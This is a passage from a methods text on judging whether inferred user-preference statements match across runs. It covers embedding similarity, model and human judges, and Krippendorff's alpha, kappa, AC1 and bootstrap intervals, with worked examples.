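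*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) shows that embedding similarity can fail to separate paraphrases from negations, though it tested general English sentences rather than preferences. For example, nine embedding models gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a close paraphrase cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, but gave the sentence and its negation 0.93 to 0.97. No model scored the paraphrase higher. Across the whole dataset, among pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. But negated pairs always scored between 0.6 and 1, so a threshold low enough to accept most paraphrases will also accept many negations.

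The likely reason is that cosine similarity follows wording more closely than meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated the effects of wording and meaning using a small set of constructed sentence pairs, which again were not preferences. Each original sentence had variants that agreed with it or contradicted it, in similar or different words. All nine embedding set-ups almost always gave the higher cosine to the pair with more similar wording. When overlap in wording was held constant, the set-ups gave the higher cosine to the pair that agreed in meaning between 44% and 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test of a deployed system, instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug had a cosine of 0.9608.

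Frias also tried five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on agreeing and on contradictory pairs) was 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the best was 0.700. The ideal threshold typically shifted by about 0.26 between pairs with much and with little shared wording, so no single threshold suited both. These figures come from only ten original sentences for each of two tasks. The choice of embedding model also matters a great deal, since the two strongest models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when the amount of shared wording was equal.

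Preference statements are probably hard for embeddings to tell apart because they are short and formulaic. "Prefers short replies" shares two of its three words with "prefers long replies" and none with "likes brevity". Frias found that, in the deployed system, changing "must" to "should" or changing a quantity was even harder to detect than negation. In preference statements, similar changes would be "insists on sources" to "likes sources", or "under 50 words" to "under 500 words". An analyst can use embeddings to shortlist possible matches and then compare direction, strength and conditions separately, since a full code has an entry for each.

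Whether "short" and "without filler" match under this rule depends on the embedding model and the threshold, which have little to do with what the user wants.

### A model as judge

A language model can judge whether two statements mean the same thing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave GPT-4o an inferred and a true description, asked it to consider how each would affect a user's writing, and had it rate their similarity on a five-point scale from "not at all similar" (0) to "extremely similar" (4). A single score for a whole description is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a 2 could mean that half the components match exactly or that all of them match loosely. Even identical descriptions scored an average of 3.87 rather than 4.

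Kim and colleagues used a finer procedure for the CUPID benchmark. A model splits both descriptions into checklist items, then scores each item by whether following the other description would cover it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Averages of these scores give precision and recall.

"Prefers short replies" and "prefers replies without filler" each express one preference. Removing filler makes a reply shorter but not necessarily short, and a short reply has less room for filler but may still contain some, such as an opening compliment. A reasonable judge would score coverage at 0.5 in both directions. For other pairs, coverage differs by direction. "Prefers replies under 50 words without filler" fully covers "prefers short replies", which covers only part of the longer statement. An analyst who needs a yes or no must decide whether partial coverage counts and whether coverage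 in one direction is enough. If one direction is enough, a long, detailed statement could match nearly everything in the other list.

GPT-4o's ratings of 230 pairs of preferences and checklists agreed with the majority vote of human raters at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.769. This is good evidence for using a model as a judge, at least with synthetic preferences like these. The judge may still make the same assumptions as the model that wrote the statements, such as treating a dislike of filler as a wish for short replies. Using a second model and presenting each pair in both orders are worthwhile checks.

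### Human judges

Human judgment is the obvious standard, but people often disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues recruited 90 raters and obtained three ratings for every pair, and the alpha between raters was only 0.467. GPT-4o's higher alpha doesn't prove that it judges better than a person, because it was compared with the majority of three ratings, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The researchers also removed items on which all three raters gave different answers, and those were presumably the hardest.

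Some of this disagreement may come from how the question is worded. A rater who looks for a common topic will accept "short" and "without filler" as the same, while a rater who imagines the user choosing between replies may not. It would be more precise to ask raters whether two users, one with each preference, would ever choose differently. Raters shouldn't know which run produced a statement or the cosine similarity of the pair, and the analyst should include a few pairs of opposite preferences to check that raters are paying attention.

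Most studies cannot afford to have people judge every pair. Six runs with ten statements each produce 1,500 pairs between runs (15 pairs of runs × 100 pairs of statements), which require 4,500 judgements with three raters. Kim and colleagues paid £2.25 for eight pairs, a rate at which these judgements would cost about £1,270 for a single user. People are more useful for checking a cheaper rule on a sample of pairs.

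### Equal vote vectors

An analyst can also ignore the wording and compare the statements' vote vectors, which Inverse Constitutional AI already produces. Two statements with the same vector favor the same replies throughout the data, so the analyst could count them as the same preference. This method distinguishes opposites such as "prefers short replies" and "prefers long replies" because they favor different replies.

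The weakness of this rule is that its verdict depends on which comparisons happen to be in the data:

| Kind of comparison | Vote of "prefers short replies" | Vote of "prefers replies without filler" |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter reply has less filler | the shorter reply | the shorter reply |
| The replies have equal length, and one has less filler | not applicable | the reply with less filler |
| The shorter reply has more filler | the shorter reply | the longer reply |

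If all ten of the user's comparisons are of the kind in the top row, the vectors are identical and the rule merges the two statements, but only because length and filler go together in these data. If we add five comparisons of each of the other two kinds, the statements agree on only 10 of 20. An analyst can write such comparisons, for example by pairing a 60-word answer that includes 20 words of pleasantries with a 150-word answer that has none. The user doesn't have to judge them, since only the statements' votes matter. A merger based on the original ten may be acceptable to an auditor who wants to summarise past votes. Someone building an assistant should add the extra comparisons, because the assistant will eventually have to write a long answer without filler.

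Narrow statements cause a different error. "Dislikes emojis" and "prefers rhyming replies" have identical vectors if no reply contains an emoji or a rhyme, because neither statement ever applies. This could happen often, since Clifford and colleagues found that many principles from Inverse Constitutional AI apply to almost no comparisons. The analyst should leave out comparisons to which neither statement applies, and judge whether the two statements match only if a minimum number of comparisons remain.

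Requiring identical vote vectors is also too strict, because a model's votes are noisy. Suppose a statement applies to all ten comparisons and each vote has an 80.5% chance of staying the same when the model votes again, which is the average that Clifford and colleagues measured. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the same vector twice is 0.805¹⁰, or about 11%. A workable rule therefore needs some tolerance, and a natural benchmark is how often a statement's votes stay the same when the same model votes again.

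Two lists can have the same reconstruction accuracy without expressing the same preferences. Constitutions in the same study reproduced roughly 65% of people's choices. Two lists with that accuracy could be right about largely different comparisons and make the same prediction in as few as 30% of cases.

### Three models and one interview

An interview study shows how poorly a published reliability figure can reflect the matches it is based on. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each analyse the same transcript six times, looking for themes. The transcript came from one interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment, so the results concern themes in a conversation rather than preferences. A program grouped themes whose descriptions had a cosine similarity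 above 0.70 and kept those that appeared in at least three of the six runs as "consensus themes".

The paper reports a mean kappa of 0.907 for Gemini across the 15 pairs of its six runs, and interprets this as almost perfect agreement. Yet none of Gemini's six consensus themes appeared in all six runs. Two appeared in five runs, one in four, and the other three in three.

Those counts determine how often the runs agree. Two runs agree about a theme if both contain it or neither does. For a theme in k of six runs, that is true of k(k−1)/2 + (6−k)(5−k)/2 pairs of runs. A theme in five runs gives agreement in 10 of the 15 pairs, a theme in four runs gives 7, and a theme in three gives 6. The same sum for all three models produces a surprising order:

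| Model | Runs that contain each consensus theme | Agreement between pairs of runs | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 39 of 75 (52%) | 0.853 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 39 of 60 (65%) | 0.842 |

Gemini has the highest kappa but the lowest agreement on its consensus themes. The list omits rarer themes, but including them couldn't raise Gemini's agreement above 67%, because a theme found in one run gives agreement in only 10 of 15 pairs of runs, and a theme found in two runs gives agreement in 7. Kappa corrects for chance, so it can't exceed raw agreement, and a mean kappa of 0.907 can't come from these matched themes alone.

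Jain and colleagues report computing kappa over the "presence/absence" of themes, but they don't list the themes or any other units that entered the calculation. The kappa values are high enough to suggest that there were many units. With yes-or-no codes, a single disagreement among n items lowers kappa by at least about 2/n, so Gemini's highest kappa for a pair of runs, 0.977, would require some 85 items. But the program embedded at most ten themes per run, and for some outputs with many themes it compared strings of text instead. Kappa and the consensus list may therefore rest on different units or different matching rules. Kappa may instead have covered headings the prompt asked for, such as the therapist's methods and the clients' experiences, which every run would fill in. Quoting 0.907 as the reliability of Gemini's themes would be premature until someone traces the calculation through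 the project's public code.

Gemini's themes may also be more stable than 50% suggests, because the matching of themes looks doubtful. According to the paper, "Creative Liberation" was a consensus theme for GPT-4o and Claude but not for Gemini. Claude's version describes clients who overcome perfectionism through ketamine and art therapy. But Gemini's first consensus theme, "Overcoming Creative Blocks", describes a client who overcame perfectionism through ketamine therapy and began to paint. Most readers would surely match the two. If the program missed similar matches between runs of the same model, it undercounted the runs that contained each theme.

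### Which measures predict better writing

Builders of writing assistants may care less about whether two descriptions mean the same than about whether they lead to equally good text. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined this with PLUME, the set of email and summary tasks on which they tested PROSE. They formed every possible subset of each simulated user's true preferences and had a model write with only that subset as its description of the user. GPT-4o then rated how well each text exhibited all of the true preferences, from −2 to 2. Across both tasks, four measures of the description had the following correlations with the quality of the text:

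| Measure | Correlation with text quality |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: whether the description is closer to this user's true preferences than to any other user's | 0.39 |
| BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their words | 0.68 |
| Length of the description | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's five-point similarity verdict | 0.73 |

Accuracy did worst, and the researchers point out that it cannot distinguish a partly correct description from a fully correct one. Length did nearly as well as the judge, even though it doesn't measure similarity. Every description in this test was a subset of the true preferences in their original wording, so longer descriptions contained more of them. None contained a paraphrase, an invented preference or an opposite, so the test doesn't show which measure best compares "short" with "without filler".

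The judge looks weaker when applied to descriptions that models had inferred. On the email task, averaged over four models, two variants of CIPHER scored 1.67 and 1.69 for similarity to the true preferences, against 1.47 for PROSE. But the emails written with CIPHER's descriptions scored 0.33 and 0.25 for quality, against 1.24 for PROSE's. An analyst who ranked the methods by similarity would have chosen CIPHER, which led to worse emails. GPT-4o also played the user in these experiments, so real users might rate both the descriptions and the emails differently.

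### Calibrating a matching rule

A match means little unless the analyst knows how often the rule matches unrelated statements. In Cao's data, pairs that people considered very dissimilar mostly had cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, or between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family of models. A threshold of 0.70 could therefore accept many unrelated pairs with one embedding model and few with another. The analyst can estimate the rate of false matches by applying the rule to statements inferred for different users. Some of those matches will be genuine, since many people like short replies, but the rate still shows how much agreement would arise if the runs had described different people.

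The baseline should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a match. If any two unrelated statements have a 5% chance of matching, a statement compared with a list of ten has a 40% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The WIMHF study found a similarly high baseline, with a match rate of 33.3% for random features.

The analyst also needs to compare the rule with human judgement on a sample that includes clear matches, borderline pairs and opposites, and to report false matches and missed matches separately. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on measuring social concepts with embeddings, recommends comparing scores with expert ratings. It also recommends checking whether the result holds with a closely related embedding model and whether the score merely reflects topic or style. The human sample should include statements not used to tune the rule, preferably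 from more than one source. Frias tried to repair the cosine rule by accounting for shared wording, fitting the repair on one collection of sentences and testing it on two others. Balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first of these but only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

A study should report its results at several thresholds, chosen before anyone sees the agreement they produce. A theme that appears in five of six runs at a cosine of 0.70 may appear in only three at 0.80, which lowers agreement from 10 of 15 pairs of runs to 6 even though the model's output is the same. If two runs share 80% of their preferences at one defensible threshold and 20% at another, the study hasn't established whether the method is reliable.

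## Krippendorff's alpha for inferred preferences

Once an analyst has decided which statements express the same preference and has written a full code for each preference, two runs can apply a code to the same comparisons to produce the table used to calculate an agreement coefficient. Two runs that labelled at random would match in some rows, and the percentage of matching rows doesn't account for this. Krippendorff's alpha does, by comparing the disagreement in the table with the disagreement that random labelling would produce. The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and other media, but the formula doesn't depend on the type of material.

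### Calculating alpha by hand

Suppose both runs label each of ten comparisons "yes" if it supports the preference "prefers short replies" and "no" otherwise. Both label the same three comparisons "yes" and the same six "no", and they disagree on the remaining one.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) starts from a table of coincidences, which counts pairs of labels given to the same comparison. The table counts each comparison twice, once in the order Run A, Run B and once in reverse, because neither run has priority. The three comparisons that both runs labeled yes therefore give six yes–yes pairs, the six that both labeled no give twelve no–no pairs, and the one on which they disagree gives one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair.

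| | yes | no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **yes** | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **no** | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| **Total** | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Let o_ck be the number of pairs that combine the values c and k, n_c the total for value c, and n the total number of labels. Let δ²_ck be the difference between two values, which for a yes-or-no code is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Then

Do = (1/n) Σ o_ck δ²_ck = (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10

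De = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck = 2·7·13/(20·19) = 0.479

α = 1 − Do/De = 1 − 0.10/0.479 = 0.79

Do is the observed disagreement. De, the expected disagreement, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, will differ. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 7/20 × 13/19, and the chance of drawing a no and then a yes is the same. An alpha of 0.79 means that the runs disagreed about a fifth as often as random draws would.

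Alpha is 0 when coders agree only as much as chance predicts, and it falls below 0 when they disagree more than chance predicts. Coders can agree on most items and still be close to chance. In Krippendorff's example, two coders agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

The same table works for more than two runs. A comparison with m labels has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair counts as 1/(m − 1), so every label has equal weight. Three runs with the labels yes, yes and no add 1 to each of the yes–yes, yes–no and no–yes cells. Krippendorff calculates alpha for one variable at a time, so an analyst can report a separate alpha for each code. An average over the codebook could hide a code that no two runs apply the same way.

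### Why rare preferences have lower alphas

Suppose the same runs also apply "dislikes emojis", and few of the replies contain emojis. Both runs label one comparison yes and eight no, and they disagree on the tenth, so Do is still 0.10. But there are now 3 yes labels and 17 no labels, so De = 2·3·17/(20·19) = 0.268 and alpha is 0.63.

Alpha falls because two labels drawn at random from the pool would usually match. Chance would produce 73% agreement, compared with 52% for the code about short replies, so 90% is a smaller improvement over chance. In a more extreme case, one run labels a single comparison yes and the other labels none. Raw agreement is still 90%, but De is 0.10 and alpha is 0. If both runs label everything no, De is 0 and alpha is undefined, since the data contain no evidence that either run can recognise the preference.

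A larger hypothetical example suggests that this is mostly correct behaviour, although many researchers treat it as a defect, often under the name "prevalence paradox". Suppose two coders each label 95% of comparisons correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on about 90% of comparisons however common the preference is. If half of a large set of comparisons truly support the preference, their alpha is 0.81. If only 5% do, it is 0.45. In the second case, each coder finds about 48 of the 50 comparisons in every 1,000 that support the preference and wrongly adds about 48 others, so half of the yes labels are false. Anyone using those labels should know this, but can't tell it from the 90% agreement.

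The coders in the example were equally good in both cases, so an alpha of 0.81 for one code and 0.45 for another doesn't prove that the first has the clearer definition. The difference may come entirely from how often each preference occurs in the sample.

Small samples make this problem worse. In the emoji example, changing one label can raise alpha from 0.63 to 1 or lower it to −0.06. An analyst can add comparisons in which a rare preference is likely to apply, but Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, want the units to be at least approximately a random sample of the material. A study that adds such comparisons should state that its alpha describes the enriched sample. Reporting the three counts (both yes, only one yes, both no) beside every alpha would let readers judge the agreement for themselves.

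High raw agreement with a low alpha is common. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. None of the texts concerned chatbot preferences. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the three human coders had raw agreement above 85% but alphas below 0.45. The coders agreed 90.0% of the time on a code about commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.372, and 88.0% of the time on a code about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.734.

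*PIVOTSBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about relationships between people, reports a similar case. Annotators gave identical labels on one dimension 86.23% of the time, above the average for all dimensions, but alpha for that dimension was only 0.64. The paper attributes this to imbalanced labels and concludes that the annotations are consistent and stable. That conclusion is fair for the common label, but the low alpha is a reason to look at the disagreements before trusting the rare one.

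Dividing the data into groups can also produce a low alpha. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive material from text, reports alpha separately for different types of passage. Annotators nearly always redact some types and nearly always leave others alone, so within each type De is close to zero and alpha is low. The same would happen if an analyst calculated alpha only for comparisons in which one reply is ten times longer than the other. If nearly every label is yes, a single disagreement can lower alpha to 0, even though the difficult distinction is between that group and the rest.

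### Preferences with ordered strengths

If one run rates a preference as strong, a second run that rates it as mild is closer to agreement than one that finds no preference. When the levels are ordered, alpha can account for this through δ². The ordinal version of δ² adds half the number of labels at each of the two levels to the number of labels at all levels between them, then squares the total.

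Suppose two runs rate ten users' liking for short replies as none, mild or strong. They agree on nine users, rating four as none, two as mild and three as strong. The table shows alpha for two possible disagreements about the tenth.

| Ratings of the tenth user | Alpha, levels treated as unrelated | Alpha, levels treated as ordered |
|---|---|---|
| mild and strong | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| none and strong | 0.85 | 0.76 |

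The first case has 8 "none" labels, 5 "mild" and 7 "strong". The squared difference between "mild" and "strong" is (2.5 + 3.5)² = 36, while the squared difference between "none" and "strong" would be (4 + 5 + 3.5)² = 156.25.

Accounting for the order of ratings can change alpha substantially in real data. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on four levels from sure loser to likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76. Alpha fell to 0.48 when they ignored the order of the levels, because most disagreements were only one level apart.

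The analyst should decide whether the levels are ordered before seeing the results, so that the results don't influence which version of alpha is chosen. If a program places "not applicable" between "prefers long replies" and "prefers short replies", it will wrongly treat a failure to find evidence as a moderate opinion.

### Several preferences at once

Evidence often supports more than one preference. One run may assign both "prefers short replies" and "prefers replies that cite sources" to a comparison, while another assigns only the first. If only identical sets counted as agreement, this would be complete disagreement.

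MASI distance, which Passonneau (2006) introduced in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, gives partial credit when two sets of codes overlap. It is one minus the product of Jaccard similarity and a weight. Jaccard similarity is the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either. The weight is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they share no codes.

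| First run | Second run | Jaccard similarity | Weight | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, cites sources | short, cites sources | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| short, cites sources | short | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| short, cites sources | short, formal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| short | cites sources | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight penalizes subsets less than partial overlaps because a run that reports a subset of another run's codes may just have been less thorough, whereas in a partial overlap each run makes a claim that the other doesn't. Even so, if one run reports two codes and the other reports only one of them, the distance is already 2/3. MASI also treats all codes as equally different, so replacing "prefers short replies" with "prefers long replies" gives the same distance as replacing it with "prefers a formal tone".

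To calculate alpha, the analyst treats each set of codes as one value and uses the MASI distance in place of δ². Suppose two runs code ten comparisons. Both assign {short} to four, {short, cites sources} to two and no code to three. On the remaining comparison, one run assigns {short, cites sources} and the other assigns {short}. The observed disagreement, Do, is (2/3)/10 = 0.067. The pool contains nine sets with only {short}, five with {short, cites sources} and six empty ones, so the expected disagreement, De, is 0.60 and alpha is 0.89. If any difference between two sets counted as full disagreement, alpha would be 0.85.

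Identical sets become rarer as coders assign more codes. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies code students' written answers about how they used AI. All three models assigned the same set to 82% of answers on a question about changes in students' AI use, which averaged 1.2 codes per answer, and to 38% on a question about the steps in students' work, which averaged 2.6. Average Jaccard similarity fell much less, from 0.92 to 0.76, because one marginal code can break an exact match. In a preference codebook with 20 codes, if two runs agreed on each code 97% of the time and disagreements on different codes were independent, their sets would match in 54% of comparisons.

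A single figure for whole sets of codes doesn't show which codes have low agreement, so analysts should also calculate agreement for each code separately. Geng and colleagues did this with Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha. Kappa was at least 0.61 for 90 of the 95 codes that occurred in at least 5% of answers. The other five were all fairly rare, occurring in 5% to 8% of answers, and had raw agreement of at least 93%. The researchers left out kappa for rarer codes because it is unstable for them. That is sensible, but an auditor looking for a rare harmful preference would need more evidence about those codes.

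Besides MASI, researchers can use a separate version of alpha for units with several unordered codes. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for it. The two methods measure distance differently, so researchers should name the one they used.

### Empty sets and missing labels

In the example with sets of codes, both runs left the same three comparisons without a code. MASI alpha normally counts two empty sets as perfect agreement. If the analyst removes those comparisons, alpha drops from 0.89 to 0.71. The empty sets had raised alpha by adding three agreements and by increasing the expected disagreement, because an empty set is at distance 1 from every non-empty set.

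Alpha can legitimately be reported with or without empty sets. Agreement on empty sets is a real success if part of the task is to recognise when no preference applies, but it is easy to achieve if the analyst added many irrelevant comparisons. Reporting both figures takes little effort, and the difference can be important. In the interview study by Tamme and colleagues, models applying their own codebooks left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages uncoded.

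A failed output should count as a missing label, not as an empty set or a "no". Alpha was 0.79 in the first worked example, but suppose the lone "yes" was unmatched because the other run returned no answer and the program recorded this as "no". With the failure recorded as missing, the nine remaining comparisons all match and alpha is 1. Recording failures incorrectly can also make alpha too high, since two failures recorded as empty sets count as agreement.

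Alpha can handle missing labels without discarding a whole run. A comparison with labels from three of four runs still contributes its pairs, while one with a single label drops out because it has nothing to pair with. Krippendorff demonstrates this with four observers and twelve units, where 7 of the 48 possible values are missing and another has no partner. The remaining 40 give an alpha of 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories. Alpha doesn't correct for labels that are missing systematically. If a model fails to produce labels mostly on long, difficult comparisons, alpha will mainly measure agreement on the easier ones.

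### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Other coefficients use the same labels but define chance agreement differently. For two runs and ten comparisons with 90% raw agreement, they give these results:

| Both yes | One alone | Both no | Alpha | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
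| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Percent agreement is easy to understand, and it is the right figure for estimating how often a second run would change a label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it beside alpha and kappa because lopsided labels, which are common in safety evaluations, can lower those coefficients even when judges usually agree. Percent agreement is a poor basis for comparing codes, since agreement is easier with fewer categories or one dominant label.

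Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of yes labels. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this gives coders a higher score when they differ systematically. Suppose two runs label ten comparisons, agreeing on three yes labels and three no labels and disagreeing on the other four. If each run labels two of those four yes, kappa is 0.20. If the same run labels all four yes, kappa rises to 0.31, even though one run now has seven yes labels and the other has three. Alpha is 0.24 in both cases. Kappa is easier to defend when the two coders have different roles, for example when an analyst compares a model's labels with the user's own answers. It is also useful for comparison with older studies that report only kappa.

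Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, pools the labels of all coders and works for any number of coders. It mainly differs from alpha because it lacks a small-sample correction, so the two are nearly equal with hundreds of comparisons. It is a reasonable choice if the categories have no order and every comparison has the same number of labels. Alpha is more convenient when some labels are missing, or when the labels are ordered strengths or sets of codes.

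Gwet's AC1 assumes that coders guess only in hard cases. If almost all labels are "no", most cases were presumably easy and little of the agreement was luck. For a yes-or-no code with a share p of "yes" labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), while Fleiss' kappa estimates it as p² + (1 − p)². The two estimates add up to 1, so one falls as the other rises.

Fleiss' kappa and AC1 can differ widely for the same answers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of preference judgements, annotators answered yes to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for these answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Raw agreement must have been about 88%, but chance agreement is 79% under kappa's formula and 21% under AC1's.

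AC1 is informative if the preference is plainly absent from most comparisons and the analyst wants to know whether runs reliably leave it out. It shouldn't be the only coefficient reported for a rare preference. The last row of the table has the highest AC1, even though the two runs never found the preference in the same comparison.

### The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.667

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the argument for 0.80 to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, where researchers looked for correlations between hand-coded variables. He observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. The 0.80 threshold therefore comes from experience with one use of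 coded data, and inferred preferences mostly have other uses.

Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.80 reliability threshold for data that train a classifier. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders' errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. They measured reliability with Cohen's kappa and report that alpha gives similar results. When the errors were random, the network learned well even from labels with low reliability, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to do the same, so testing it against the coder's labels overstated its performance. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

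Their simulation didn't involve preferences, but its result should concern anyone who trains an assistant on inferred ones. A model that assigns "prefers short replies" too often may do more harm than one that makes random mistakes, even if the first model has the higher alpha. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are associated on only the items where they disagree. An association points to a systematic difference between the coders, though its absence doesn't rule one out.

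The thresholds also don't adjust for how the analyst calculated alpha. Treating the newspaper ratings as ordered raised their alpha from well below 0.667 to well above it, and removing three uncoded comparisons lowered alpha in the example with sets of codes from above 0.80 to below it. The thresholds don't adjust for averaging either. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the alpha for one annotator's grades was 0.571, below both thresholds, but the reliability of the panel's average grades was 0.802. A study that uses the majority label of several runs should assess the reliability of that majority label.

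The consequences of an error are a better guide to how high alpha should be than the thresholds are. An alpha of 0.70 may be enough for an assistant that asks the user to confirm each inferred preference, but it would be a weak basis for publishing a claim that a group of users favors toxic replies. The thresholds are still useful as targets that researchers set before they see their results.

### Intervals when each person supplies many comparisons

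An alpha from a sample is an estimate, so it should be reported with an interval. Hayes and Krippendorff use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the existing data with replacement. For the newspaper articles, their program drew 239 pairs of ratings at random, recalculated alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They also report the share of results below a required minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for 0.80. These shares are more informative than the point estimate of 0.76.

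Preference data usually need a different version, because several comparisons come from the same person. If one user writes ambiguous requests, runs may disagree on all of that user's comparisons. Drawing comparisons individually treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow. The analyst should draw people instead:

1. Draw as many people as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
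2. Include all the comparisons of each person drawn, with the labels from every run.
3. Recalculate both Do and De, and then alpha.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Suppose 20 users supply ten comparisons each, half of all labels are yes, and two runs disagree on 20 of the 200 comparisons. Alpha is about 0.80. If all the disagreements come from two users, resampling individual comparisons gives an interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.88, while resampling users gives roughly 0.50 to 1.00. About 12% of the user resamples omit both of these users and so contain no disagreements. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty because the study observed only two users on whom the runs disagree.

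Tamme and colleagues faced the same problem with passages from interviews. Their original analysis drew passages individually and held De fixed, so it ignored the grouping of passages within interviews and the uncertainty in De. They therefore report their alphas without intervals and make no claims about significance.

The bootstrap can't show how alpha would vary between users if the study has only one, and with five or six users its intervals are rough. Some draws may contain only "no" labels, which leaves alpha undefined. This happens about 11% of the time when a program draws individual comparisons from the ten in the emoji example. The analyst should report how the program treats such draws. Drawing people also leaves out the variation that would come from further runs.

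### Testing a model as a substitute coder

Before using a model instead of people to code thousands of comparisons, an analyst should compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A high alpha between runs of the model isn't enough to justify using it.

Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison with 13 models and three doctoral students who applied the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. These models therefore agreed with the students about as well as another student would have. But the students had no training or practice with the codebooks, and matching an alpha of 0.28 doesn't support using either the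 models or the students.

A formal test has to show that the difference is small, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace one member of a group of human coders at a time with a model. They calculate alpha before and after each replacement and repeat this on bootstrap samples, using the same items for both groups. They then use two one-sided tests, one for each limit, to check whether the average change in alpha lies within a margin. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction the analyst sets.

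They tried the method with GPT-4o mini on film ratings, which are a kind of preference, and on judgements of whether statements were true. The model passed on films and failed on truthfulness:

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coders in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
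| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model's pass on films is weak evidence for using a model to code preferences. The model was prompted to rate films as an average viewer would, so it wasn't coding evidence about somebody else. The human alphas were also so low that there was hardly any agreement for the model to reduce. The groups were large too, and He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one coder shrinks in proportion to the number of coders. Even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008 on the truthfulness task.

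The failure is equally hard to interpret. The model changed alpha by only 0.002, but the margin varied greatly between repetitions. The test also treats bootstrap samples as separate observations, so drawing more of them can lower the p-value without any new ratings, as tended to happen on the film data.

A more convincing test for preference codes would use three or four trained people and require them to reach an acceptable alpha with each other first. The researchers would set the margin in advance, say 0.05, and bootstrap an interval for the change in alpha by resampling users. They would accept the model only if the whole interval lay inside the margin. They should also check the model's rate of yes labels, since a model can assign one preference too often and still leave alpha almost unchanged.

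### Whether runs of one model are independent coders

All of these calculations assume that the coders worked independently. Hayes and Krippendorff require observers to follow the same instructions without working together, and they want observers who are common enough that other researchers could find similar ones. They also require the units to be independent of each other.

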